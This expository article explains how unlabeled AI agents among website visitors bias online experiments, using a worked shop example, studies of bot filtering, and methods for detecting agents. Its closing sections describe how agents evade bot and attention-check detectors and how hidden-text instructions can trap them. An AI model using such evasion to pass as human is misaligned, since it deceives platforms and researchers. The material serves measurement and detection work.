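# Inferring causal effects when you cannot tell which participants are AI agents

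## Platforms where people and AI agents look alike

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure or how much a redesigned web page adds to sales. Its most trusted tool is the experiment, and online platforms run experiments all the time. Some of the participants are now AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions on a platform, for itself or for a person. Agents browse, post, bid, trade and buy alongside people, and the platform's records often don't show which participants are agents. An experiment then measures a mix of human and agent responses, although the analyst usually wants to know how the people respond.

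Suppose an online shop tests replacing the specification table on its product pages with large photographs. It shows the new page to a random half of its visitors and the old page to the rest, then compares what the two halves spend. Most visitors are people, but a few are shopping agents that use their owners' browsers, accounts and saved cards. The shop's log records each visitor's account, page version and spending, and an agent's row looks just like one from its owner. If the photographs please people but leave agents with less text to read, the measured difference in spending combines the two groups' responses and may not describe either group.

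### Who goes unlabeled, and why

That log does not record whether each visitor is a person or an AI agent. This unrecorded attribute is the visitor's latent type. Four kinds of participant tend to go unlabeled, for different reasons.

Software runs some of the accounts that post and comment on social platforms as if they were people. Their operators hide this because readers would presumably discount praise for a product or a candidate if they knew a program had written it. Attempts to create fake accounts are common elsewhere on the web. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, classed 70.5% of registration sessions as fake-account attempts in its data from banking, gaming, technology and travel sites for the third quarter of 2026. This figure does not measure how many attempts succeeded.

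Delegates, a more innocent case, are agents that shop, book or answer questions for a principal, the person or firm they act for. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, treat such agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and pay. They also describe an experiment in which crowd workers wrote down what kinds of paid online study they liked, and a language model could then rank the available studies for them. An agent that chooses surveys for a worker could, with little change, fill them in too.

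Most delegates are unlabeled because they reach websites in much the same way as their owners. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agents as extensions to the Chrome browser, so the agent works in its owner's browser window with the same logins. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs its own browser on a machine in the cloud, but it appears to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Arkose found that 97.7% of sessions by legitimate agents disclosed no verified identity.

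An agent is labeled as such when it pays through a commerce protocol, an interface designed for agents that gives them direct access to a store's checkout. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, tracks orders that agents placed across its network. Protocols carried 85% of those orders in the week of September 7, but only 20% by the week of November 23. The other 80% went through the store's own pages, where the agent fills the cart and enters the payment details as a shopper would. Principals may also prefer that their agents go unlabeled, since Shahidi and colleagues list a wish to obscure one's identity among the reasons for using an agent. A retailer that blocks agents, as Amazon has blocked Muse, gives their makers another reason not to identify them.

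Auctions and financial exchanges have had automated bidders and traders for much longer. Much of this software follows fixed rules and uses no AI model, so the wider term "automated participant" fits it better. It covers any account, bidder or trader run by software, with or without an AI model. These markets record few details: a price and someone to bill for a bid, and a price, a quantity and a time for an order. The transaction goes through regardless of how the bidder or trader made the decision, and trading firms have good commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

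Other people use AI for part of a task. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. In Marketplace's *AI shopping agents are shifting the retail advertising landscape* (2026), independent commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman said that shoppers commonly find products and track deals with AI, then click "buy" themselves. Job applicants do something similar when they use software to polish their essays. Shahidi and colleagues note that this can raise applicants' chances of being hired while obscuring how much of the effort was theirs. These cases carry no label because the platform receives only the finished essay or the person's own click.

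This last group also makes a participant's type harder to define. A workable rule is to classify participants by who acts on the platform. Someone who asks a chatbot which tent to buy and then buys it counts as a person, though the advice may change how they respond to a product page. If an agent buys the tent, the participant is the agent. The rule is harder to apply when an agent fills the cart and its owner places the order, and a real log will contain many such visits.

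### How common agents are

Published figures for 2026 range from more than half of web traffic to one in several thousand orders, mostly because the sources count different things.

The largest figures cover all automated traffic. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also sells bot management, attributed 57.6% of web requests in mid-2026 to bots, a figure that IBM's *The web's top user?* reports with caveats. Much of that traffic is search indexing and scraping, which are far older than AI agents, and one question to a research agent may set off 20 searches. *The Agentic Web Index*, from Known Agents, a company that sells analytics for agent traffic, counts visits across more than 5,000 websites and attributes 35% to bots, with 28% of the bot traffic related to AI. Its ranking of the most active kinds of bot includes shares as small as 0.2% but has no entry for agents that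 drive a browser on a user's behalf. Either such agents are rare on those sites or many of them pass as people, and we cannot tell which from the index.

Agents that act for someone make up only a small share even of AI traffic. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that DataDome, another company that sells detection, recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter. Two Meta crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, made about half of them. Browsers controlled by agents made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of that month's AI traffic if the quarter's requests were spread evenly.

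HUMAN Security, which also sells detection, measured a 7,851% rise in agent traffic over a year, a figure repeated by Fortune (2026). After that growth, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, according to a company figure reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that after Muse arrived, agent traffic on the sites HUMAN protects rose in October 2026 to 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level. Muse accounted for 59% of October's agent traffic. Meta said that month that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, which verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold surge over 45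 days.

All of these firms have something to gain from traffic that looks large and alarming, and each sees only its own customers' sites. Their figures also differ, with HUMAN's early count putting Muse at 72% of daily agent requests and DataDome putting it at 33% of agentic browser requests in September, when DataDome detected it for only the last nine days of the month. A company with a different business has also reported growth in agent traffic. commercetools, whose software runs online shops, saw traffic from shopping agents quadruple in a month during the Black Friday period, according to *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026).

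Retail statistics can also lead readers to confuse visits by AI agents with visits by people whom an AI assistant referred. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that "AI traffic" to American retail sites grew 91% over the year before. Adobe counts consumers who click on a link in a chat service or an AI browser, so the figure is meant to count people, and the shop's experiment should classify these visitors as people too. Such visits are still rare in some places. Across the Known Agents sites, AI chat accounts for 0.1% of human visits.

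Agent activity is rarest in orders. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Stripe, a payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about one dollar for every 2,000 of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe recorded over the same days a year earlier. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, put agents at about one order in 6,150.

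*美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a much higher share, 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of their value, and attributes it to Forter. These percentages don't match the article's own order values. It puts the average agent order at about $217 and the average ordinary order at $98, so 0.4% of orders would be about 0.9% of value. The two shares presumably come from different sets of orders, so they are best read as "well under 1%".

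The shop needs to know the share of agents among the visitors who enter its experiment, which none of these figures measures exactly. HUMAN's October data suggest that the share depends heavily on the page. Product and search pages received 85% of agent requests, while checkout received 1.9%. A test on a product page will therefore include many more agents than the shop's orders would suggest, and most of them will leave without buying.

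### Two effects and one missing column

Statisticians describe the shop's problem by giving each visitor two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the amount the visitor would spend with the old page, and Y(1) is the amount the visitor would spend with the new page. The effect of the new page on that visitor is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). The table gives invented values for eight visitors. Two of them are agents, which is a far larger share than shops see among their orders today but makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

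| Visitor | Type (not in the log) | Old page, Y(0) | New page, Y(1) | Effect | Page shown | Spend in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | $20 | $30 | +$10 | New | $30 |
| 2 | Person | $0 | $20 | +$20 | Old | $0 |
| 3 | Person | $40 | $40 | $0 | New | $40 |
| 4 | Person | $10 | $20 | +$10 | Old | $10 |
| 5 | Person | $30 | $50 | +$20 | Old | $30 |
| 6 | Person | $0 | $0 | $0 | New | $0 |
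| 7 | Agent | $60 | $40 | −$20 | Old | $60 |
| 8 | Agent | $50 | $50 | $0 | New | $50 |

The effect column averages $5. This is the pooled effect, the average effect of a treatment over all participants, both people and agents. The shop can't calculate it directly because each visitor sees only one page, so the other potential outcome never happens.

Randomization avoids this difficulty. When visitors are assigned to pages at random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including how many agents they contain, so the difference in their average spending estimates the pooled effect. Here the new-page group spent $30 on average and the old-page group $25, a difference of $5. The assignment in the table happens to give exactly the pooled effect. With only eight visitors, the estimate from a random assignment would often be far off, but it would be close with many thousands.

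But the effect differs by type. The human effect, τ_H (tau-H), is the average effect on people alone, which is +$10 in the table. The average effect on agents, τ_A, is −$10. A shop with the type column could recover both by comparing people with people ($23.33 against $13.33) and agents with agents ($50 against $60). A shop without the column would find an effect of $5 and reasonably but wrongly conclude that photographs have half their actual effect on people.

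A confounder influences both the treatment a participant gets and the outcome, so the two move together even if the treatment does nothing. Adobe found that visitors referred by an AI service were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. Budget is a likely confounder in this comparison. In a survey behind PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026), heavy users of AI shopping expected to spend 46% more than average, and people with more to spend might well have bought more without any help from AI.

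Random assignment removes this worry for the comparison between pages, but not for comparisons between people and agents, because visitor type isn't randomly assigned. Forter's average agent order this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Part of that gap may reflect what people use agents to buy, such as travel, where agent orders averaged $509. Similarly, τ_H and τ_A describe how two groups respond to a page, and the difference between them need not equal the effect of a given shopper switching to an agent.

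One participant's treatment or behavior can also affect another participant's outcome, which is called a spillover. Suppose the shop has one tent left, and visitor 7 buys it if shown the old page but not if shown the new one. The next person who wants the tent then spends nothing if visitor 7 saw the old page and something if visitor 7 saw the new one, whichever page that person sees. Two potential outcomes per visitor are no longer enough, because the person's spending depends on which page someone else saw.

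The human share, q, is the fraction of participants who are people, which is 6/8 or 0.75 in the table. Each participant also has a type score, Q, which is the estimated probability that the participant is a person. It might come from a detector that uses mouse movements or network addresses. The scores are calibrated if each score matches the fraction of people among the participants who have it, so that 80% of participants with a score of 0.8 are people. If the scores are calibrated, their average over all participants equals q.

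A shop might have a good score for every visitor, only a rough idea of q, or neither. It will nearly always have the table's last two columns, which record the page and the spending. What can it learn from them about τ_H, the effect on people, without the type column?

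## How unlabeled agents change what a study measures

The shop can estimate the pooled effect from the page and spending columns. A little algebra shows what it must also know about the agents to calculate the human effect, τ_H.

### The pooled effect is a weighted average

Suppose N visitors enter the experiment, qN of them people and (1 − q)N of them agents. The pooled effect is the sum of all the individual effects divided by N. The people's effects add up to qN × τ_H, since τ_H is their average, and the agents' effects add up to (1 − q)N × τ_A. Dividing the total by N gives

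pooled effect = q × τ_H + (1 − q) × τ_A

For the eight visitors in the table, that is 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × (−$10), or $5.

Random assignment balances the number of agents between the pages, so the latent type doesn't confound a randomized test, provided there are no spillovers. The shop's estimate of the pooled effect is sound, but reading it as the effect on people would be a mistake.

By the same equation, the error (the pooled effect minus τ_H) is (1 − q) × (τ_A − τ_H), the agent share times the gap between the two effects. With the table's gap of $20, an agent share of 1% shifts the estimate by 20 cents, and 25% shifts it by $5. The estimate is correct at any agent share if agents respond as people do, but it has the wrong sign if they respond strongly enough in the opposite direction. For example, with six people and two agents, a τ_A below −$30 would make the pooled effect negative even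 though people spent $10 more.

Knowing q isn't enough to determine τ_H. A pooled effect of $5 and a human share of 0.75 are consistent with the table's values, but also with a τ_H of $0 and a τ_A of $20, in which case the photographs have no effect on people. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, under stated assumptions. The shop's experiment identifies the pooled effect but not the human effect, however many visitors the shop adds.

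### Agents that don't respond

An agent that reads prices and stock from the page's code might shop exactly the same way on both pages. If all agents did, τ_A would be zero and the pooled effect would be q × τ_H. With 20% agents, this dilution would reduce the measured effect to 80% of the human effect.

Dilution also lowers an experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. The random error in a difference between two averages is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With a 20% agent share, the effect is 0.8 times as large, so the shop needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many visitors to keep the same power. It needs 1.11 times as many with a 5% share and four times as many with a 50% share.

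These multiples assume that agents don't change the variance of the outcome, which is rarely quite true. Suppose 4% of people buy and agents never do. If 20% of visitors are agents, 3.2% of all visitors buy, the variance falls by about a fifth, and the shop needs only 1.26 times as many visitors as it would without agents, which is roughly enough to include the same number of people. Agents that occasionally place large orders would instead increase the number of visitors needed.

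Unlabeled agents can shrink the absolute difference in purchase rates without changing the relative gain. Suppose a new page raises people's purchase rate from 4.0% to 4.4%, a relative gain of 10%. If a fifth of visitors are agents that never buy, the measured rates are 3.2% and 3.52%. The difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32 percentage points, but the relative gain is still 10%. If the agents instead buy at a rate of 1% on both pages, the measured rates are 3.40% and 3.72%, and the relative gain drops to 9.4%.

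A shop that knows q, and is confident that agents don't respond, can undo the dilution by dividing its estimate by q. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, did the same for Twitter experiments in which 1 to 10% of the treatment group had opted out of the feature being tested. Someone who has switched off personalized notifications can hardly respond to them, so it was fair to assume an effect of zero. A shopping agent receives the new page like everyone else, so assuming zero for it is closer to a guess.

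The division can produce very large estimates when the remaining share is small. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested an AI sales assistant that chats with visitors to shopping and travel sites. Revenue per visitor rose 10.0%, and 8.07% of the visitors who were offered the assistant wrote to it. Dividing the gain by that share gives an increase of 123.9% among those who wrote. Tannenbaum presents this figure only as an illustration, because it assumes that the assistant had no effect on anyone else, including those who saw its greeting and ignored it.

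### When the mix of visitors changes

A comparison over time, unlike a randomized one, can be biased by a change in the share of agents. Suppose 4% of people and 1% of agents buy, and the shop changes its page for everyone on the same day. Before the change, 5% of visitors are agents, so the purchase rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 1%, or 3.85%. Afterwards, 20% are agents, and the rate is 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 1%, or 3.40%. The purchase rate has fallen by about 12%, and the shop may well blame the new page, though neither people nor agents have changed their behavior.

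Type is now a confounder because it affects purchases and the agent share rose when the page changed. The false effect equals the change in the human share times the gap between human and agent purchase rates, here −0.15 × 3 percentage points. This error comes from the gap in ordinary behavior, so it arises even if people and agents would respond identically to the new page. Such shifts can happen quickly. For example, a shop that redesigned its pages in September 2026, the month Muse arrived, would have had trouble separating the effects of the two changes.

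Analysts often correct for trends by subtracting the change at a similar shop that kept its old page. That works here only if, at both shops, the agent share changed by the same amount and the gap between people's and agents' purchase rates is the same. It would fail if, for example, an agent maker launched its product in one shop's country before the other's.

Counts of readers have the same weakness. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views of Wikipedia had fallen roughly 8% from the year before. Pew Research Center estimates that bots made more than 88 billion views in 2025. Wikipedia has averaged about 508 million views a day over the past decade, so 8% of a year's views is about 15 billion. Mistaking about a sixth of the bot views for human ones would hide a fall of that size.

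A changing mix can also mislead someone who compares randomized tests. With the table's effects, a test with 5% agents would show a gain of $9, and a later one with 25% agents would show $5. A team might conclude that shoppers had tired of the photographs. Tannenbaum estimated the sales assistant's effect separately for each week to check whether its novelty was wearing off, but a growing share of unresponsive agents could also make the estimates fall.

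### When the treatment changes who delegates

Even a column that correctly labeled every participant as human or agent would sometimes mislead, because the treatment can change who uses an agent. Suppose an experiment shows an old page to 1,000 shoppers and a new, more tedious page to another 1,000. In each group, 800 shoppers are keen and 5% of them buy, while 200 are casual and 1% of them buy. On the old page everyone shops for themselves, so 42 of 1,000 humans buy, or 4.2%. On the new page the casual shoppers send agents, which make the same 2 purchases the shoppers would have made themselves. That leaves 40 purchases by 800 humans, or 5.0%. Comparing only the humans shows a gain of 0.8 percentage points, even though the new page didn't change what anyone bought.

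In this example, the treatment affects whether a person or an agent does the shopping, so the people left in one arm are no longer comparable with the people in the other. The pooled comparison, which shows 42 purchases per 1,000 shoppers in both arms, is still valid, but only if the shop assigns pages to accounts and counts an agent's purchases with its owner's. If the shop assigns pages to browser sessions, an agent running in the cloud arrives as a new visitor and may see the other page. The shop could estimate an effect on people if it grouped accounts by a trait fixed before the experiment, such as whether the owner had used an agent in the previous month.

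Comparing shoppers who use agents with shoppers who don't can also mislead researchers about what delegation does, because people choose whether to delegate. Milli and colleagues studied a similar choice on Twitter. For four features, including the curated feed and personalized push notifications, they compared users who had kept the feature with users who had opted out. They then checked each comparison against a randomized experiment on the same feature, with millions of users in each case. Adjusting for plausible confounders didn't help much. All the adjusted estimates were poor, and for three of the four features they had the wrong sign.

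### Removing suspected bots after assignment

If agents distort the estimate, experimenters can try to find and delete them, as they already do with ordinary bots. They often identify bots with rules about how fast or how much a visitor clicks. These rules misclassify some visitors, and in a randomized test the errors are especially harmful when the treatment changes the behavior that the rule uses.

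Microsoft Research's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* (2020) describes how a team increased the number of rotating cards in an image carousel on the news site MSN from 12 to 16. The team expected engagement with the page to rise, but the data showed a decrease. Some users had engaged with the longer carousel so much that a bot-detection algorithm classified them as bots and excluded them from the analysis. After the team fixed this, the result reversed.

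*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite error in a 2021 eBay experiment, where the test version slowed the site down in one country. One of eBay's rules classed visitors as bots if they did too much in a short time, and on the slower version many bots no longer acted fast enough to be flagged. The two arms differed in size by about 11% in that country. Suppose the extra visitors in the test arm bought nothing, while 4% of the others bought something. The test arm's purchase rate would then be 3.6%, and the new version would appear to have lost eBay a tenth of its buyers.

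Using the same rule in both arms doesn't prevent this. Each visitor has two potential classifications by the filter, one for each page, just as each has two potential amounts of spending. The visitors who remain are comparable across arms if the filter would classify each visitor the same way on either page. Rules based on facts fixed before assignment, such as the network address or behavior on earlier visits, meet that condition, but many rules based on behavior after assignment don't.

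Tannenbaum's recent experiment uses both kinds of rule. Between May 1 and September 30, 2026, Tannenbaum randomized 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites. Some saw no assistant, some saw Javo, which Tannenbaum's own company sells, and some saw the same chat window running GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 20 of the sites, others could chat with the usual human staff. The analysis leaves out traffic with known crawler signatures or data-center addresses. It also leaves out sessions that had no scrolling or lasted less than a second, "identically in all arms".

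The one-second rule is probably harmless, because the assistant's greeting took 25 seconds to appear. The scrolling rule is more worrying, because Javo could search the catalog and put items in the cart, so a buyer who would otherwise have scrolled through a product list might not scroll at all. If the filter deleted that sale, Javo would look worse than it was. The filter would also delete a visitor who asked one question and left without scrolling, and losing such non-buyers would make Javo look better. We can't tell which error is larger without knowing how many sessions the filter removed from each arm. Tannenbaum lists a rerun with stricter bot filtering among the planned checks but gives no result for it.

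Tannenbaum notes a similar problem with comparing only visitors who engage with a chat window. This normally breaks randomization, because the treatment can change who engages. Tannenbaum gives good reasons to think the comparison of Javo with GPT-5.2 avoids the problem. The two chat windows look identical, visitors send their first message before either model has written anything, and the engagement rates were nearly equal, at 8.07% and 8.06%. This reasoning doesn't extend to the scrolling rule, since much of a visitor's scrolling happens after the assistant appears.

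The filter probably also let many delegates through, because an agent working in its owner's browser may scroll and usually takes longer than a second. Strictly, the study's estimates are pooled effects over whoever passed the filter, although Tannenbaum writes that it measures selling to people and not to agents. The agent share was probably small in those months, so including agents is unlikely to have changed the 10.0% figure much.

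### Counting visitors as a check

Experimenters look for this kind of damage with a sample-ratio check. If the experiment assigns visitors evenly, the two arms should be nearly equal in size, and a chi-square test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Microsoft runs the check before showing anyone an experiment's results and flags the experiment if that probability is below 1 in 2,000. According to Microsoft Research, about 6% of the company's experiments had a mismatch. The check exposed the errors at MSN and eBay.

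The check can miss smaller errors. Suppose each arm has 50,000 visitors, 4% of whom would buy on either page. The new page makes 500 keen shoppers look like bots, and a fifth of them would have bought. After filtering, the new-page arm has 49,500 visitors and 1,900 purchases, a purchase rate of 3.84%. The check passes because chance produces a gap of 500 visitors or more about one time in nine. The shop therefore sees a false 4% relative fall in its purchase rate. For comparison, Tannenbaum expected the sales assistant to raise purchases, bookings and sales leads by 2 to 7%.

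Some platforms deliberately make the check less sensitive. With millions of visitors, a chi-square test flags differences too small to matter, and Nie and colleagues write that deviations of 0.1% are common at eBay. They added a tolerance that starts at up to one percentage point of an arm's share. False alarms fell sharply, and 95% of the remaining alerts were correct, up from 28%. The method caught 48% of the cases in which the arms differed by more than 1%, although some of those cases had small samples, where such a gap is unremarkable.

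The check also measures only how many visitors remain, not who they are. If a filter wrongly removes 500 people from an arm and wrongly keeps 500 bots there, the count is still exactly right. The check also cannot detect agents that no filter has touched, even if they make up a third of the participants, because random assignment splits them evenly between the arms.

Tannenbaum ran the check on each site and traced the problems at the two flagged sites to duplicated events from a consent banner. The totals are harder to explain, because every site was supposed to split visitors equally between Javo and GPT-5.2, yet the Javo arm has 5.6 million visitors and the other has 5.7 million. The engagement figures show that the gap is about 100,000, so it isn't due to rounding. With more than 11 million visitors, chance would seldom produce a gap of even 10,000. Excluding sessions from the two flagged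 sites may account for part of the gap, and a small imbalance across many sites is hard to detect at any one of them.

The gap is too small to overturn the result. Even if none of the missing visitors would have bought anything, restoring them would lower Javo's revenue per visitor by less than 2%, and Tannenbaum puts Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 at 16.9%. But the gap does suggest that something in the data processing treated the two arms differently.

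### When an agent acts for someone

So far each agent has counted as a participant in its own right, but a delegate acts for a principal, whose gains or losses may matter more than what the agent does. Visitor 7 in the table, an agent, spends $20 less on the new page, which reduces the shop's revenue. The agent's owner might be happy with the cheaper tent, or might find that it leaks. A log of pages and payments doesn't show which.

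An agent's purchases are an unreliable guide to its owner's wishes because owners can't put those wishes fully into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that, on average, people communicated their preferences more effectively through their own choices than through a written prompt. An agent that works from a prompt alone may therefore buy something its owner would not have bought. The decision to delegate isn't a reliable guide to welfare either. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a randomized negotiation experiment with 243 people, participants did not prefer the form of AI help that served them best.

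Even so, agents' behavior reflects a good deal about the people they act for. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that then negotiated the price of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide, and neither side gained anything if they failed to agree. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting. Participants were paid according to the average share of the $4,000 that their two agents won, so they all had the same goal, and differences in taste or in attitudes to risk shouldn't have affected the prices.

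The participants' individual characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in results, even though the agents never saw those characteristics. A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained 63%. If the agents had been interchangeable negotiators, one person's results would have differed from another's only because of the language model's randomness.

The researchers also had people negotiate with each other directly over the same car. Results varied at least as much between agents as between people. Participants' gender and personality helped predict results in both cases, but some of the relationships reversed when agents negotiated. Imas and colleagues attribute part of the variation to "machine fluency", the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal. An analyst who mistook the agents' results for human ones would find real links to the traits of the people the agents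 represented, but some would be the reverse of those found when people negotiate for themselves.

Using a better model made little difference in that experiment, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, stronger agents got better prices. Anthropic interviewed each participant about what they had to sell and how they liked to negotiate, then gave them a Claude agent to trade real belongings in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Opus, and two mixed Opus with Haiku, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that, across 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The negotiating style that participants had asked for barely mattered.

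Differences in setting may explain the disagreement. The car buyers and sellers wrote a whole strategy, rehearsed it and earned money if it worked, so their instructions contained more than a preference for friendly or aggressive bargaining. Either way, τ_A depends on who delegates, how well they write instructions and which model carries them out. It could change when a company updates its model, even if the shoppers stay the same.

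### The pooled effect or the human effect

A shop deciding whether to launch the new page has good reason to want the pooled effect. It earns revenue from both people and agents, and without a type column it has to show them the same page. If the photographs bring in an extra $5 per visitor, 100,000 visitors bring in an extra $500,000, whoever places the orders. If the agents cut their spending by more than the people raised theirs, launching the page would lose money, and deleting the agents from the analysis would hide that loss.

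This argument assumes that the mix of visitors after the launch will match the mix in the experiment. Given the effects in the table, the gain of $5 at a 25% agent share falls to zero at 50% and becomes a loss beyond that. A seller who knows τ_H and τ_A separately can calculate the break-even share in advance and recompute the gain as the share changes. Neither calculation is possible from the pooled effect alone, so the human effect is useful even to a seller who cares only about revenue.

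Many other studies aim to measure the effect on humans. A social platform that tests a warning on false posts wants to know whether it makes people less likely to share them, and accounts run by software that ignores the warning make the measured effect smaller. Advertisers mostly pay to reach people, so they also need the human effect. An economist who runs a price test may want to know how human shoppers respond to prices, but an average that includes AI agents also depends on which software is in use that month.

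But when agents act for people, the human effect covers only customers who still shop for themselves and leaves out those who send agents. As delegation spreads, the people who shop for themselves may become a smaller and less typical group. An experiment could cover both groups by assigning pages to account holders and tracking what each one ends up paying, keeping and returning. It would still need to link each agent to its owner, and an agent that checks out as a guest may leave no such link.

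## How platforms try to tell agents from people

A shop that wants to estimate the human effect needs information about the agents among its visitors, and it usually gets this from a detector. A detector can estimate the human share q or give each visitor a type score Q. The reliability of either number depends on the detection rate (the fraction of agents the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate (the fraction of people it flags by mistake).

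Most published studies that test detectors on AI agents use purpose-built websites or online surveys. The surveys provide better evidence because the researchers are paying for human answers, can add test questions, and can compare online respondents with people they have watched fill in the same form.

### Network addresses and browser traces

Each request to a website comes from a network address and includes a description of the browser. A script on the page can also read the screen size, fonts, time zone and other details, which together make up a browser fingerprint. Platforms can use this information to detect many older bots, which often run in data centers or in browsers with no visible window. It is less useful for detecting an agent that runs as an extension in its owner's browser, because the agent's address and fingerprint are the owner's.

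*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test website, where each had to book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. A classifier used only fingerprints to label each visitor as a person or a particular agent, and its average F1 score was 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and rarely puts anyone else in it. In many of its mistakes, the classifier confused one agent with another, because ChatGPT's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use left identical fingerprints on the same Mac.

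That score is only weak evidence that a shop could detect an agent running in a customer's own browser, which is the harder problem. No agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. An agent running in a student's own browser would presumably have had the same fingerprint as the student. Agents in the cloud are easier to detect. For example, ChatGPT Agent's sessions all showed 13 processor cores, regardless of the operating system listed, though this clue will stop working once the company changes its machines.

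### Timing and pointer movement

Scripts can also record when a visitor presses each key, how the page scrolls and what path the pointer takes. In *FP-Agent*, people moved the pointer across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Three of the agents averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any person, and most of the others pasted their text or filled in the field directly. With these behavioral signals, the classifier's F1 score rose to 0.999.

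The behavioral classifier's score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 when it was trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third. Adding browser fingerprints brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents were running on the same machines as in training, so a real site couldn't count on that recovery.

Detectors built for older bots may also miss agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to separate people from simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three detectors each labeled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth caught them all. When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third class, all the models they tried detected every agent, even when the agents replayed recorded human pointer paths.

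Choudhary and colleagues attribute this success to the automation software that Claude used to control the browser, which doesn't produce the stream of events that a physical mouse does. The detector therefore recognizes the software, and an agent that controls its browser by other means might not leave the same trace. The human data are also a weak match for the agent data, because the people were solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse while the agents filled in forms and read articles. Detection stayed perfect even after the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the task, but the human and agent data still come from separate sets of recordings.

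Some people behave a little like agents. Someone who uses a screen reader or navigates by keyboard may hardly move the pointer, and a password manager fills in a form instantly. In surveys, people paste for many reasons. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This is a reason for suspicion, but someone who copies a question does not necessarily submit a chatbot's answer.

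### Text and answer patterns

Software that detects AI writing usually scores one passage at a time. Survey answers are short, and an agent can write them in the voice of a particular person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six existing detectors on survey answers in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. The human answers came from three surveys from 2017 to 2019, before language models were in wide use. They had models polish those answers, write new ones from the question alone, or imitate a specific respondent through the whole survey.

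The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The best detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93 on answers that an AI wrote from the question alone. On AI imitations of whole respondents, the best detector for each setting averaged only 0.61.

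The agents were easier to recognize from a full set of answers. They answered more of the optional questions, varied less in answer length, rarely gave very short answers and stayed slightly closer to the question. In a survey about mental health in tech jobs, agents filled in 10 open-ended fields, while people filled in 2. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie combined these four signals into one score, using five responses known to be human as a reference, and raised the average AUROC to 0.75.

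The combined score is a real improvement but still a poor filter. With the threshold set to flag 5% of people, it caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. It also needs answers to several open-ended questions, and its average fell to 0.66 when the agents were told to skip questions and write less. Visitors to the shop's product page write almost nothing that could be scored.

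### Test questions

Survey designers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the second option, to catch careless people and simple bots. Language models follow instructions well, so these checks now do little to stop them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When one question told people to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

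Small models can pass such checks too. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three open models 600 times on a survey they had built. All three passed the attention checks on its text and image pages in every run. The page code listed each question's type and possible answers, so the models often needed to read only the code.

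Newer tests look for abilities that people lack. A "reverse shibboleth" is a question that software can answer easily but almost no person can. Another test includes an instruction in transparent text, which an agent may read and obey but a person never sees.

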